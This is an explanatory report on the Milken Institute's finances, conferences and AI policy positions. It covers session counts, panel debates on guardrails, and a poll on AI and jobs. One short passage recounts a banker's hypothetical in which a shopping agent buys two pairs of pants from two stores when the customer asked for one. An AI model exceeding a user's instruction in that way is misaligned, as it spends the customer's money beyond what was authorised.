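# The Milken Institute and AI risk: its conferences, policy positions and influence

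## The Milken Institute and how its conferences work

The Milken Institute is a think tank in Santa Monica, California. It is best known for its Global Conference, which brings several thousand investors, executives and public officials to Beverly Hills each May. Artificial intelligence has become one of the conference's main subjects. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia designs the chips used by most large AI systems, was a keynote speaker in 2026.

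The Milken Institute's conferences bring together investors and executives who decide which AI companies get capital and how fast other firms adopt the technology, along with a few people who write the rules. Warnings about AI can change how anyone builds or deploys it only if some of these people hear them. But many of them also stand to make money from AI, and the conference has reason to keep them happy because it depends on their fees and sponsorship. As the 2026 conference opened, Richard Ditizio, the Institute's chief executive, said in a press release that "the pace of technological change is outrunning the institutions built to govern it" (*A World Reshaped by Disruption. A Conference Built to Respond*, 2026). It is much harder to establish whether the conference does anything about that gap than to establish who came and what they paid.

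### Who runs the Institute and who pays for it

Michael Milken founded the Institute in 1991 (its tax form gives 1989). He had made a fortune in the 1970s and 1980s by building a market for "junk bonds", the high-yield debt of risky companies. In 1990 he pleaded guilty to securities fraud and tax violations, and he paid a $600 million fine. According to the magazine Spear's, he served 22 months in prison, and President Donald Trump pardoned him in 2020.

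The Milken Institute is a nonprofit and calls itself nonpartisan. Its *2024 Impact Report* (2025) describes four divisions: finance, health, strategic philanthropy (advice to wealthy donors and foundations) and international work. AI is in the finance division, where it shares a portfolio with geo-economics and climate resilience. The Institute released 352 publications in 2024, including 56 reports and 56 essays by speakers at its events. The essays give their writers' opinions. A recommendation is the Institute's policy position only when the Institute makes it in its own name.

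The institute's revenue rose from $47.6 million in 2016 to $389.0 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *The Milken Institute*, a compilation of the charity's tax filings. Contributions made up 91.6 percent of the 2024 total. A single year's revenue is a poor guide to the size of the operation because large gifts and pledges arrive unevenly. Revenue was only $60.0 million in 2018 and $264.7 million in 2023. Spending was $151.4 million in 2024, almost the same as the year before.

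Conferences are a smaller share of that spending than the Institute's reputation might suggest. Siviq's *The Milken Institute*, an automated rendering of the 2024 filing, lists $17.9 million for conferences and meetings, not counting staff pay and travel, and $52.4 million for grants, much of it for medical research. Land, buildings and equipment made up $633 million of the Institute's $1.53 billion in assets. Part of that is presumably the Milken Center for Advancing the American Dream, a museum that Milken opened next to the White House in September 2025.

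Milken chairs the board and draws no salary. The board has 12 voting members, according to Siviq's rendering. Four of them are Milkens, and two others have business relationships with the family. American charities of this type may leave donors' names off the public copy of their filings, so the public accounts don't show how much of the institute's money comes from people with a stake in AI.

### The Global Conference

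The Institute held its first Global Conference in 1998 and its 29th on May 3–6, 2026, at the neighboring Beverly Hilton and Waldorf Astoria hotels. Published attendance figures conflict, mainly because the Institute issues one number when a conference opens and another after it ends. On the first day of the 2025 conference, the Milken Institute (2025) announced 5,000 attendees from more than 80 countries. Its later count, in the Milken Institute's *Event Recap Report* (2025), was more than 4,000 from 67 countries. The Milken Family Foundation, the founder's family charity, also uses the lower number in *Milken Institute*. In 2026 the later count was higher, with 4,000 attendees announced on opening day and about 4,500 reported in the Milken Institute's *Highlights* (2026). The later counts deserve more trust because the Institute knew by then who had attended, but they are still the Institute's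 own figures.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance announced on opening day | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Attendance reported afterwards | more than 4,000 | about 4,500 |
| Countries represented, reported afterwards | 67 | 72 |
| Public sessions | 172 | 165 |
| Private roundtables and events | 119 | 133 |
| Speakers | more than 1,000 | more than 1,000 |

More than 65 government officials from more than 15 countries took part in 2026, including the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios and the US senators Ted Cruz and Mark Warner. But most of the audience works in finance. Colin Tate (2026), in *What I took away from the world's 'festival of private capital'*, estimated that as many as 70 percent of attendees came from fund management, private equity or venture capital. Tate publishes a magazine for institutional investors and was attending his tenth Global Conference on a free press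 pass. He described the 70 percent as a "rough count" and put total attendance at roughly 5,000, which is higher than the Institute's own figure. He compared the event to an expensive trade show and listed the ethics of AI among the matters that "felt like subtext rather than subject".

The often-repeated ticket price of $25,000 dates back to at least 2023. Fortune's *Global elite heads to Milken conference in California* (2023) gives it as the starting price of an annual membership package that includes the cheapest ticket, and adds that some attendees get discounts. Bloomberg Law's *Billionaires and CEOs Meet for Milken as LA Reels From Crises* (2025) also has tickets starting at $25,000. Reports for 2026 disagree. Tate gives a minimum of $25,000 and a price of up to $150,000 for a private buyer in the weeks before the event. The Korea Daily's *Milken Global Conference Opens in Beverly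 Hills as Global Leaders Gather* has early registration starting at $35,000 and the price later passing $75,000. The two reports may be describing different packages.

The Institute's 2024 filing reports $3.2 million in program service revenue, the line where charities normally report event fees. That equals about 128 tickets at the list price of $25,000. Either most people attend for far less than that, or the Institute records most of what members and sponsors pay as contributions. The membership package makes the second explanation plausible, but the filing is not enough to confirm it.

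According to Tate, there were more than 120 sponsors in 2026. The Milken Institute's *Sponsors* page lists a single underwriter at the top, followed by Platinum, Gold, Silver and Bronze sponsors, and separately lists "strategic partners" who support the Institute all year.

The Institute streams its public sessions online for anyone to watch, and counted more than 450,000 views in 2026. Private sessions grew from 41 percent of all sessions in 2025 to 45 percent in 2026. Some are invitation-only, and some are also off the record, meaning that nobody may quote the participants publicly. The Milken Institute's *What Matters Now* describes a 2026 series for large investors as invitation-only, but the Institute still published the names of speakers, including Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund. A 2025 meeting of technology leaders was both invitation-only and off the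 record. The Milken Institute's *Leaders in Technology* says the meeting would focus on the economic benefits of AI, along with digital assets, infrastructure and the policies that keep "innovation ecosystems" competitive. It mentions security as something to balance against innovation and competition.

People may speak differently in the closed sessions, which makes it hard to judge the conference by its recordings. Bloomberg Law's *Milken Elite Mask Private Angst Over Trump With Public Optimism* (2025) describes executives who were upbeat about markets on stage while guests at closed-door events and parties voiced worries about tariffs. Executives may treat AI the same way, in which case the public panels understate how worried they are, but the Bloomberg account concerns trade and the economy.

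The Global Conference is one of 250 events the institute holds each year, Milken told the business magazine Worth in the interview *The Milken Institute Is Forging New Futures*. The larger events on the institute's 2026 calendar (Milken Institute, 2026) include an Asia Summit in Singapore, a Middle East and Africa Summit in Abu Dhabi, symposiums for investors in Hong Kong and Mexico City, and meetings on finance and on health in Washington. The institute also holds smaller "dialogues" in South Florida and the Hamptons.

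### What counts as AI risk

"AI risk" means any harm that AI may cause, so two people on the same panel can use the phrase to mean entirely different things. It helps to separate three kinds of risk.

*Economic risk* is harm through lost jobs, unequal gains, failed investments or financial instability. For example, an employer might give a clerk's work to software. The Milken Institute's 2026 panel *AI Reimagining Wealth and the Workforce* was partly about AI's effect on jobs.

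*Misuse and accident risk* covers deliberate harm by people who use AI and unintended harm when a system fails. A fraudster might clone a chief executive's voice to order a bank transfer.

*Catastrophic risk* is the possibility of mass casualties or loss of human control through advanced AI. It would include a model helping a small group make and release a pandemic virus, even though this is misuse, because the category is defined by the scale of the harm.

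Investors have a professional reason to talk about economic risk, because it affects their portfolios. Catastrophic risk would fall on everyone, and no single fund gains much by paying to reduce it. So it would be unsurprising if an event like this one focused on jobs and market bubbles and gave catastrophic risk little time on stage. That would not prove that attendees dismiss the larger dangers.

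### What would count as influence

A conference can affect what happens with AI in several ways, and each calls for its own evidence.

The Institute's influence is easiest to trace when a law or rule changes. The evidence would be a recommendation the Institute made in its own name, a later law or rule with the same content, and some sign that officials took the idea from the Institute rather than from the many others asking for the same thing. Worth's article credits the Institute with driving forward the 21st Century Cures Act, a US law on medical research, and the creation of ARPA-H, a federal agency that funds health research, but it doesn't provide this evidence. The evidence is more complete for opportunity zones, a 2017 tax break for investment in poor areas. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the Treasury had issued guidance, at the Institute's request, that let earlier investors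 benefit from newly designated zones, so both the request and the matching rule are on record. This case doesn't involve AI, but it sets a fair standard for claims about the Institute's influence on AI policy.

Agenda-setting is influence over which questions people discuss, rather than what they conclude. Milken claims something close to this for his events. He told Worth that "we don't try to indoctrinate you" and that the key is to get people to see the world with new eyes. Evidence of agenda-setting would be a question that came up at the conference before legislators, boards or reporters took it up, preferably with some of them saying they first heard it there. The Institute counted 6,976 news stories from the 2026 conference by May 18, but press counts cannot show agenda-setting, because a reporter who quotes an executive in Beverly Hills might have written much the same story from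 New York.

The timing suggests that the conference followed the news in taking up AI as a general subject. Conrad Kiechel, who runs the Institute's programming, said in the Los Angeles Business Journal's *Global Conference Kicks Off* (2026) that AI had been an important thread "ever since the launch of ChatGPT", by which point AI was already widely discussed. The conference could still have been early on a narrower question, such as how to finance data centers or insure against AI failures.

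Introductions that lead to deals are the everyday business of the conference and the hardest kind of influence to document. The Korea Daily's reporter called it a "massive networking hub" where strangers trade business cards as soon as they sit down. Milken told Worth that the Institute might spend three hours on the seating plan for a dinner of 90 people. His favorite example is a chief executive who came to speak about the media, wandered into sessions on malaria and on doctors in Uganda, and has since given 20 to 30 percent of his time to the charity Malaria No More. Milken does not name the man, and he is not a neutral witness to the value of his own conference. Better evidence would be two named parties who both say they met there, followed by an investment or partnership that they would not otherwise have made. The effect on AI risk would also depend on what the money paid for. Financing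 a company that tests AI models for dangerous behavior and financing another data center could push that risk in opposite directions.

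## What was said about AI at its conferences

The word "regulation" appeared in the title of an AI panel at the Global Conference in 2024 and again in 2025, but in no AI session's title in 2026. Yet in the Milken Institute's *The Business of AI* (2026), the transcript of a panel, the investor Jared Carney calls AI "probably the number one topic of the conference this year". Richard Sandler of the Milken Family Foundation makes a similar guess in the Milken Institute's *Things That Will Blow Your Mind* (2026). He also recalls that the conference presented AI "maybe 10, 12 years ago", in the form of Watson, the IBM question-answering system that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011.

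### From regulation to adoption, 2024 and 2025

The listed speakers for the 2024 panel "AI's Ethical Frontier: Responsible Regulation...by Whom?" were Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California; Rob Silvers, under secretary for policy at the US Department of Homeland Security; John Quinn, founder of the law firm Quinn Emanuel; the musician will.i.am; and the chief legal officer of the translation company DeepL. The Milken Institute's *AI's Ethical Frontier* (2024) assumed that someone would regulate AI and asked whether Congress and the federal government would do it, or whether legal action by state attorneys general was "the best path forward". The goals it listed, such as unbiased and transparent AI, have more to do with everyday harms like discrimination than with catastrophe.

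The 2025 panel, "The AI Rollout: Revolution, Regulation, and Repercussions", listed no officials. Three of its four speakers worked for companies that sell AI (Google DeepMind, Amazon Web Services and the search company Perplexity), and the fourth was a partner at Quinn Emanuel. The question had changed too. According to the Milken Institute's *Part 2* (2025), it was how developers and business leaders could put innovation first and still have guardrails against misuse. That is reasonable to ask companies, since they know their own safeguards best. But nobody on the panel had the job of arguing for government restrictions on AI products, and an executive has little reason to call for them in front of a room of investors.

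The government was represented in 2025 in a separate conversation subtitled "Growth and Guardrails", in which David Trulio, who runs the Ronald Reagan Presidential Foundation, interviewed Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. In the Milken Institute's *AI's Horizon*, Kratsios sets out a strategy of "promote" and "protect". To promote AI, the government would direct its $150–170 billion in annual research funding toward priorities such as AI, remove regulations that slow new technology, and get Americans and their allies to use American chips and models. To protect it, the government would control exports of advanced chips, stop rivals from stealing research, and remove Chinese technology from critical infrastructure.

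The guardrails Kratsios described mostly keep AI away from China and do little to protect anyone from AI. He did say that the technology should reach the public "in a very safe way" and that the White House wanted an "ecosystem of trust", but he presented both as ways to get more people to use AI. Even on exports, he complained that the Biden administration's controls had kept chips from friendly countries. When Trulio asked what the audience should do, he answered, "I think we need to accelerate adoption."

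Kratsios urged the biotech industry to use breakthroughs in AI, and recommended a congressional commission's report on what biotechnology means for national security. Many fears of an engineered pandemic involve the combination of AI and biotechnology, but his examples were new medical tests and military runways that "grow themselves".

The bluntest dismissal of catastrophic risk came at the Institute's Asia Summit in October 2025. Quinn, who had been a panelist in the 2024 session on regulation, moderated. In the Milken Institute's *You and AI* (2025), he opened by saying that the panel would not discuss whether AI is an existential threat, and asked whether anyone objected. He then ruled out regulation as a topic too. He cited "AI fatigue" after years of similar panels, which suggests that earlier speakers had raised the existential question often enough to tire him of it.

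The panel's skepticism concerned AI's financial returns rather than its safety. Quinn pressed executives from IBM, Microsoft and the insurer Prudential on whether companies were earning back what they spent on AI. Grace Park of Prudential said that Microsoft's AI assistant clearly made employees more productive, but that its effect on profit was "a different conversation".

### The 2026 arguments over guardrails

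A panel in March 2026 included a real disagreement. The moderator, Nicole Valentine of the Institute, thanked four of the five speakers for being supporters. They came from TD Bank, Guggenheim Securities, JPMorgan Chase and the investment firm WorldQuant. The fifth was Karen Kornbluh, a senior adviser to the Institute who had run the AI office in the Biden White House.

Kornbluh argued for rules on AI in the Milken Institute's *AI and the Future of Digital Transformation*. She brought up the dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense over mass surveillance of Americans and whether a human must stay "in the loop". She thought Congress should settle such questions, rather than leaving them to a contract dispute. She said polls showed the public wanted guardrails and less industry influence in Washington, and she expected AI to be an issue in the 2028 presidential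 campaign. She also pointed out that a lawyer or therapist has a license and a duty to the client, while someone who takes the same problem to a chatbot may have neither protection.

Igor Tulchinsky, WorldQuant's founder, replied that "the best AI will be made with minimal guardrails". He accepted that laws might limit what AI can do, but he wanted no guardrails in the code because they would make the AI worse and the country uncompetitive. He cited Europe as evidence, but Europe's guardrails are mainly laws, which is where he said guardrails belong, so the example doesn't support his distinction. A better test would compare models with and without built-in safeguards. Valentine then moved straight to her closing question, and Kornbluh didn't get to answer him.

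The bankers had commercial reasons to want some rules. Kip Wainscott of JPMorgan said that Americans' trust in AI had fallen for three years, and that companies would hesitate to push AI on customers who didn't trust it. He asked for principles that would still apply to the next wave of technology. Jo Jagadish of TD Bank said she would not trust an AI agent with her credit card. She gave the example of a customer who asks an agent to buy one pair of red pants once the price falls to $50. The agent buys two pairs from two stores, and the customer calls the bank to complain.

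Most of the panel was optimistic about jobs. Jagadish, citing *The Economist*, said the United States had 3 million more white-collar jobs than when ChatGPT came out, including 10 percent more radiologists. This is good evidence that AI had not yet caused a collapse in office work, but weaker evidence of what more capable systems will do. Kornbluh was less sure, and cited both a forecast of economic collapse by 2028 and a Princeton study which found that models were improving without becoming much more reliable, so that companies would still need people to check them.

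Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, faced the most direct questions about safety at the Global Conference in May 2026. His interviewer was Becky Quick of the business channel CNBC, who pushes back several times in the Milken Institute's *Leading in the Age of AI* (2026). Michael Milken had interviewed Huang a year earlier. In the Milken Institute's *A New Innovation Economy* (2025), Milken begins by asking whether AI is the next industrial revolution, and Huang says yes.

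Huang argued that making AI safe is the industry's responsibility "because only we know how to do that". He compared it to making an airplane safe with backup systems and varied sensors. Since engineers can't foresee every malfunction, he said, companies have to put products on the market and fix what goes wrong. Quick raised the worry about losing control of AI, objecting that an airplane "can't decide to fly itself into the ground". Huang answered that guardrails were far better than two years earlier and that companies repaired them whenever somebody got around them. His answer addresses people who misuse a system, but not a system that does something harmful by itself. The airplane comparison also weakens his case for fixing products after release, because regulators certify a new airliner before it carries passengers.

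Huang said that countries should agree not to use AI against each other, as they have with chemical and nuclear technology. But when Quick asked whether AI was a weapon, he said no, because everyone in the audience needed AI and none of them should have a nuclear bomb. The audience laughed. His answer shows that AI is useful to ordinary people, which nobody had disputed, but doesn't establish whether some models are too dangerous to distribute.

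Quick then asked what would happen if hackers got Anthropic's Mythos before defenders did. The model was so good at finding flaws in software that the US government wanted to keep it within a small group for the time being. Huang's answer was "an abundance of cheap force", meaning large numbers of open-source models that watch for attacks and close the openings attackers use. He reasoned that defenders can be everywhere, while an attacker has to choose a target. But attackers can download open models too, and having many defensive models doesn't help a company if an attacker finds its flaws first. Huang also has a commercial interest in this approach, because running that many models would take a lot of chips, which his company sells.

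His "greatest concern" was that "science fiction stories" would frighten Americans away from using AI.

The next day's panel, "AI and Humanity: Evolution or Revolution?", had the broadest scope. The Milken Institute's *AI and Humanity* (2026) asked how people could keep control of decisions as AI influenced more of them, and how institutions could anticipate unintended consequences. The speakers were will.i.am, Suzanne DiBianca of the software company Salesforce, the forecaster Amy Webb, and Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology. Harris was the conference's clearest critic of the AI race. His speaker biography, the Milken Institute's *Tristan Harris*, describes his warnings about a "race to recklessness" toward artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people).

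The discussion seems to have centered on jobs. A summary in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Milken 2026 Global Conference*, an investor website's guide to the event, describes worries about mass unemployment and governments' failure to plan for it. One unnamed speaker predicted "a crushing economic catastrophe before these new jobs materialize". The evening before, Huang had told his audience that AI creates jobs. The summary is only a paragraph long, so Harris may well have talked about other dangers too. Webb's firm was also there on business. Before the conference, Webb and Subin's post *FTSG at Milken Global Conference 2026* (2026) promised that Webb would speak about governance and regulation, and invited attendees to discuss what it takes "to compete and win".

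### Counting the 2026 sessions

Hedge Fund Alpha also reproduced the full 2026 programme, so the AI sessions can be counted. Sessions are included if their title contains "AI", and each is counted once, under its main subject, judged from the title and the Institute's description where there is one. Fourteen of the 311 entries qualify, three of them invitation-only. This share is small for the conference's main topic, partly because the programme also lists two afternoons of playing with puppies, book signings and receptions.

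| Main subject | Number | Sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Investment and infrastructure | 7 | The AI Investment Cycle; The Business of AI; AI Infrastructure at Scale; The Institutional AI Shift; Designing at the Speed of AI; Leading in the Age of AI (Huang); Prediction Markets: Macro Signals, AI, and the Future of Discovery (invitation only) |
| Business adoption | 3 | The Productivity Shock; the Milken-Motsepe Prize in AI and Manufacturing; AI Inside the Enterprise (invitation only) |
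| Jobs | 2 | AI Reimagining Wealth and the Workforce; US Economic Competitiveness: AI, Energy, and the Workforce |
| Society in general | 2 | AI and Humanity; AI for Shared Prosperity (invitation only) |
| Health | 0 | |
| Regulation and security | 0 | |
| Catastrophic risk | 0 | |

Some of these sessions could go in another row. The Milken Institute described *The Business of AI* as a discussion of how investors judge AI companies, which puts it under investment, but the session also covered how businesses adopt AI. The host of the Milken Institute's *The Productivity Shock* (2026) told the lunch audience that "you can't sit out AI" and raised questions about energy and the workforce as well as adoption. Ten of the 14 sessions are about investing in AI or putting it to work, however they are divided between the first two rows. The panel on wealth and the workforce could make it 11, since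 the Milken Institute (2026) said the panel would explore where AI is "delivering results".

The rule's larger weakness is that it misses sessions about AI with other titles. It leaves out another conversation with Kratsios in 2026, Sebastian Mallaby's talk about his book on Google DeepMind and "the Quest for Superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people), and a session on the future of work. On a panel about international security, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and two Democratic members of Congress discussed AI and drones as a cheaper way to deter enemies, so they treated security partly as a reason to buy more AI. The zero for health is probably the most misleading, because AI could have come up in any of the many health sessions.

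### What the press reported

Journalists mostly wrote about money and the mood at the conferences. Axios' *CEOs at Milken* (2026) found AI optimism "everywhere". Michael Zeltkevic of the consultancy Oliver Wyman told Axios that there had been much more talk of a bubble a year earlier. Larry Fink, chief executive of the asset manager BlackRock, said on stage, "This is not an AI bubble. There is the opposite," because demand for AI was growing faster than supply.

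Fink put the necessary spending at about $10 trillion this decade, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *What We Took Home from Milken Week* (2026). Governments with large deficits can't pay for that, so private investors would have to. In remarks that appear in CPA Practice Advisor's *An AI Bubble?*, he said much of the money would be debt, with a big role for private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks. He recommended the investment for pension funds and Americans' 401(k) retirement accounts. BlackRock manages more than $14 trillion and has large holdings in the companies that run data centers, so Fink was not a neutral judge. A shortage today doesn't prove that customers will later pay enough to cover the debts.

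Rival investment firms were already working together to raise the money. In a Business Insider story excerpted in Ground News' *Bullish CEOs Are Betting a Wave of Investment Will Prop up Growth*, James Zelter, president of the investment firm Apollo, said that competition for deals had become less "brutal" because AI needs so much capital. On the same day, Blackstone and other private equity firms formed a joint venture with Anthropic. Sharing a deal reduces how much each firm can lose on it, but a single failure would hurt several firms at once.

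Some speakers also expressed doubts. Karen Karniol-Tambour of the hedge fund Bridgewater called the economy strong but inflationary, partly because of the need to build data centers, the radio station 97.9 WEVE reported. On a panel about financial manias, one speaker cited leaked documents in which OpenAI expected to burn through $660 billion by 2030 (Milken Institute, 2026). The speaker did not object to the technology but described the spending as "an experiment in capital markets". According to Hedge Fund Alpha's summary, the private equity firm KKR reported that 130 AI experiments at its companies had raised operating earnings by an average of 5 percent, far less than headlines suggested.

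The American Prospect (2026), a left-leaning magazine, was the harshest. Its reporter thought Fink and his fellow panelist Bruce Flatt, of the investment firm Brookfield, cared more about getting ordinary people's savings than about what AI might do for them. On a panel about mergers, speakers were excited about AI but admitted that most AI companies would fail. Alan Tannenbaum of BMO Capital Markets preferred the companies building data centers: "Who's going to build a data center? That's not that hard." Even the magazine's criticism was about economic risk. TechRadar's *'AI creates jobs'* likewise based its headline on Huang's promise about employment.

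### Does opportunity dominate?

It came first on the public programme by a wide margin. Economic risk was a clear second, with speakers warning about lost jobs, weak returns and too much debt. Misuse and catastrophic risk came up mostly when an interviewer like Quick insisted on discussing them.

The Institute scheduled panels on regulation in 2024 and 2025 and had Harris speak in 2026. It also published the transcript in which Kornbluh argues for guardrails in front of the Institute's own supporters. This is the best evidence that the Institute wasn't trying to keep criticism of AI out. But there were few such panels, and the 2025 discussion was among companies and their lawyers.

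The conference's focus on finance explains its many sessions on investment better than it explains the zeros in the table, because the programme also covered subjects outside finance. In 2026 it had public sessions on preventing gun violence, combating antisemitism and what faith means to the speakers. It could also have included an hour on AI safety, which more obviously affects the value of the audience's investments than those subjects do.

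What was said about AI in the closed sessions could change this assessment, but outsiders can't tell whether it would. These sessions included the three invitation-only ones in the count, a roundtable for technology leaders, and a private meeting on ties between Silicon Valley, Washington and the Middle East. According to Jewish Insider's *All eyes on AI as global heavyweights descend on Milken conference*, the participants at the private meeting included the United Arab Emirates' ambassador and a US under secretary of state.

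Public concern about AI rose in September 2026, four months after the conference. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, who agree on little else, had both called for stronger oversight of AI. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day. It is unclear whether the Institute responded by giving safety more time in its autumn programmes. The Asia Summit would be the natural place to look, since Quinn had opened a panel there a year earlier by ruling out discussion of safety.

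## Which AI policies the Institute has supported

The Milken Institute's clearest position on AI is that Americans need more education and training to work with it. In its yearly policy statements, the Institute also favors "responsible" AI and promises recommendations on how to regulate it, but the passages on AI name no law that it wants passed. Karen Kornbluh, the senior adviser who argued for guardrails at the March 2026 panel, made the most specific proposals, which she published under her own name.

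### Three years of policy priorities

Each year the Institute publishes a booklet of the policies it supports. *Policy Priorities and Solutions 2024* (2024) discusses AI mainly under financial technology. The Institute says it "continues to offer recommendations on the comprehensive regulatory frameworks" that AI and digital assets need, with "trust, security, and market integrity" as its principles. On health, it offers only to help people discuss the path forward for AI.

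The Milken Institute's *2025 Policy Priorities and Solutions* (2025) gave AI a second heading, this time under economic security. The Institute promises to work with policymakers and investors on "inclusive and responsible development", while protecting privacy and transparency and spreading the benefits widely. It also wants to use AI to help people who want or need to work longer. The document no longer includes the line about trust, security and market integrity.

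The Milken Institute's *2026 Policy Priorities and Solutions* (2026) adds jobs to the Institute's AI priorities. The Institute now considers how AI will reshape labor and financial markets, and which policies would prepare schools and workers. It also recommends AI-enabled drug discovery as one way to fight drug-resistant infections. For the third year, and in almost the same words, it promises recommendations on regulatory frameworks.

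The AI passages don't specify who should regulate AI, whether companies should have to test their models before release, or who should pay when a system causes harm. Both supporters of government licensing for AI developers and opponents of any new rules could agree with them. The Institute is much more precise on other subjects. For clinical trials, the 2026 booklet calls for a new coordinating office in the Department of Health and Human Services and clearer instructions for one form. The 2024 and 2025 booklets both endorse the PASTEUR Act, a bill to finance new antibiotics, by name.

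### The Computing Imperative

The Institute has gone into more detail on education. *The Computing Imperative* (Musil, Aragon and colleagues, 2025) argues that computing is now as basic a skill as reading, writing and arithmetic. The Institute published the report in November 2025 and links to it from the AI section of its 2026 priorities, so it is fair to treat the recommendations as the Institute's own.

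The researchers reviewed existing studies, attended workshops and expos, and held more than 40 private interviews with investors, technology companies, charities, universities and others. The interviews were under the Chatham House Rule, so the researchers could use what people told them but not reveal who said it. This probably made people more candid, but readers can't tell, for example, whether a call for more computing courses came from a teacher or from someone who sells them.

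Musil and colleagues make four recommendations:

1. Schools should teach computing and AI throughout the curriculum, instead of leaving computer science as an elective.
2. Universities should build computing into every discipline, strengthen the humanities alongside it, and offer shorter credentials tied to jobs.
3. Workers should be able to retrain throughout their careers and take their credentials from one employer to the next.
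4. Employers, universities and local governments should form regional "talent hubs" that support start-ups, internships and apprenticeships.

The recommendations are mainly for philanthropists, impact investors and companies, who would pay for new curricula, teacher training and retraining programs. Congress could take up some of them, but the report contains no draft law or budget request.

The evidence that schools are behind is good. Only 60 percent of public high schools offered a basic computer science course in 2024, and 17 percent of computer science teachers have a degree in the subject. It is less clear that more computing education would protect people from AI. Musil and colleagues themselves cite an analysis which found that programming jobs fell by more than 25 percent between 2023 and 2025, though they add that changes in job titles may explain some of the drop.

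They reply that engineers will still have to understand code to check what AI writes, just as schools kept teaching arithmetic after calculators arrived. But the same passage describes groups of AI agents that plan, test and debug software together, so AI is taking over some of the checking too. Their case for also teaching communication and critical thinking is stronger because it doesn't depend on how much code people will still write.

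The Institute's partner on the project was CodePath, a nonprofit that teaches computing to college students, many of them from low-income families, and has worked across almost a thousand campuses. The acknowledgments thank CodePath for supporting the project and credit its chief executive, Michael Ellison, who also wrote the foreword, with contributions that "made this work possible". CodePath would be an obvious candidate for the funding that the report recommends. The Institute was open about the partnership, and the gaps in schools are real, but a partner with less to gain might have pressed harder on whether computing courses are the best use of the money.

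### The 2026 poll on AI and jobs

On May 4, 2026, during the Global Conference, the Institute and the polling company Harris released a survey about AI and work. It belongs to a yearly series that The Harris Poll's *The Listening Project* calls a "joint venture" between the two. According to the Milken Institute's press release (2026), the survey covered 2,001 American adults, 1,280 of them workers, and 502 business leaders, all vice presidents or above at companies with at least $2 billion in revenue. The release doesn't give the interview dates or the full wording of the questions.

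| | Public or workers | Business leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Expect to be better off in five years | 27% of workers | 68% |
| The government should start preparing transition programs now | 80% of Americans | |
| Preparing workers for AI should transcend partisan politics | 83% of Americans | 90% |
| Companies can't solve the problem alone | | 88% |
| Workers who lose their jobs to AI will be on their own | 64% of workers | 66% |
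| Received no AI support from their employer in the past year | 41% of workers | |

The Next Big Think's *Live from Milken Global Conference 2026* (2026), a newsletter by two Harris executives, gives the figure for transition programs as 81 percent. Either way, the statement as they report it doesn't mention cost, so people may want the government to prepare such programs and still object to paying for them.

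Harris also tested support for six policies: portable benefits, advance notice of changes, mandatory assessments of AI's effect on a workforce, government-funded community college, tax incentives, and wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when someone takes a lower-paid job. At least 57 percent of workers and 82 percent of leaders supported each one, but only 21 to 45 percent of leaders said their companies were taking part in them. The Next Big Think blames a lack of coordination, since no company wants to move first. Another reason may be that a company can adopt some of these policies alone, such as advance notice, but not others, such as government-funded community college.

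The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Milken Institute Harris Poll Listening Project* (2026) states that "the disconnect is not about values", but its survey gives some reason to doubt that. Of the leaders, 56 percent expected entry-level jobs to be the first to go, and a quarter expected about half of today's roles to disappear by 2031. An executive can sincerely support retraining while planning cuts that the staff would oppose.

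John Gerzema, Harris's chief executive, presented the results at a conference session on the future of work. In the Milken Institute's *Abundance and Disruption*, the sharpest response came from Donald Howard of the Irvine Foundation, which funds programs for low-income workers in California. Howard rejected the popular saying that AI won't take your job but someone who knows AI will. He said many clerical and customer-support jobs would disappear, and with them a route to better work for people without a college degree. He thought the training system might need four times its current funding, and that the country would also need a stronger safety net for people who never found a new job.

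This seriously challenges the Institute's emphasis on skills. If Howard is right, computing courses will help some of the people who lose their jobs but do little for the rest. Lisa Gevelber of Google was more hopeful, describing free AI training for small businesses and teachers. She said AI was already helping small construction firms take on projects that would once have lost money. Both could be right, because what helps the owner of a growing building firm may not help a laid-off clerk.

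Howard also brought up two California bills on AI. The governor had vetoed the "No Robo Bosses Act", but the other bill had become law and requires AI companies to be open about safety features or safety incidents. Howard's foundation funds groups that lobby on such questions, but the Institute has not endorsed either measure in its policy priorities.

### What Kornbluh and Rodney proposed

Two weeks after the conference, Kornbluh used the poll to argue for new policy in *Milken-Harris Poll*, a Fortune commentary written with Libby Rodney, Harris's chief strategy officer (Kornbluh and Rodney, 2026). They start from the problem that American social insurance suits people who spend 40 years with one employer but does little for contract workers, or for anyone who needs long retraining or wants to start a company.

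They want to modernize those programs, along the lines of a recent effort to extend retirement tax credits to the self-employed. They also want to update the tax code. Citing the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, they argue that the United States taxes labor more heavily than capital, in effect paying companies to replace workers with machines even when the machines are barely more productive. If AI moves income from wages to profits, the government will also lose revenue it needs for retraining. They would expand apprenticeships for electricians, whom data centers badly need, and perhaps subsidize degrees for teachers and nurses.

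Kornbluh and Rodney are cautious about predicting how much AI will hurt employment. They cite a Stanford study that found a 16 percent fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. But they also report that the Budget Lab at Yale saw no unusual change in the labor market as a whole, and that unemployment was 4.3 percent in March 2026. The two findings are compatible because young workers in a few occupations are a small part of the labor force.

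They are less careful with the poll. According to the press release, 69 percent of workers believe AI can create more opportunities than it eliminates "with the right approach", but the article omits that condition. According to the newsletter, 68 percent of workers say they are going through the transition "largely" on their own, which the article changes to "entirely alone".

Kornbluh and Rodney open the article with safety, reporting that President Trump, in response to growing public concern, was considering a government review of AI models before their release. They then call jobs "the issue that matters most" and don't return to the review. The poll doesn't support that ranking, because it was about AI at work and none of the results in the release or the article compares people's worries about jobs with their worries about safety.

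Fortune notes that commentaries reflect only their authors' views. Like the article, the Institute's 2026 priorities address preparing workers, but their AI passages don't address taxing capital or rebuilding unemployment insurance, which remain the proposals of an adviser and a pollster. The Institute may adopt something similar, since Dan Carol, a managing director in its finance division, said in the poll's press release that his team was "developing policy responses" for governments and businesses.

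### The Advanced Technologies Initiative

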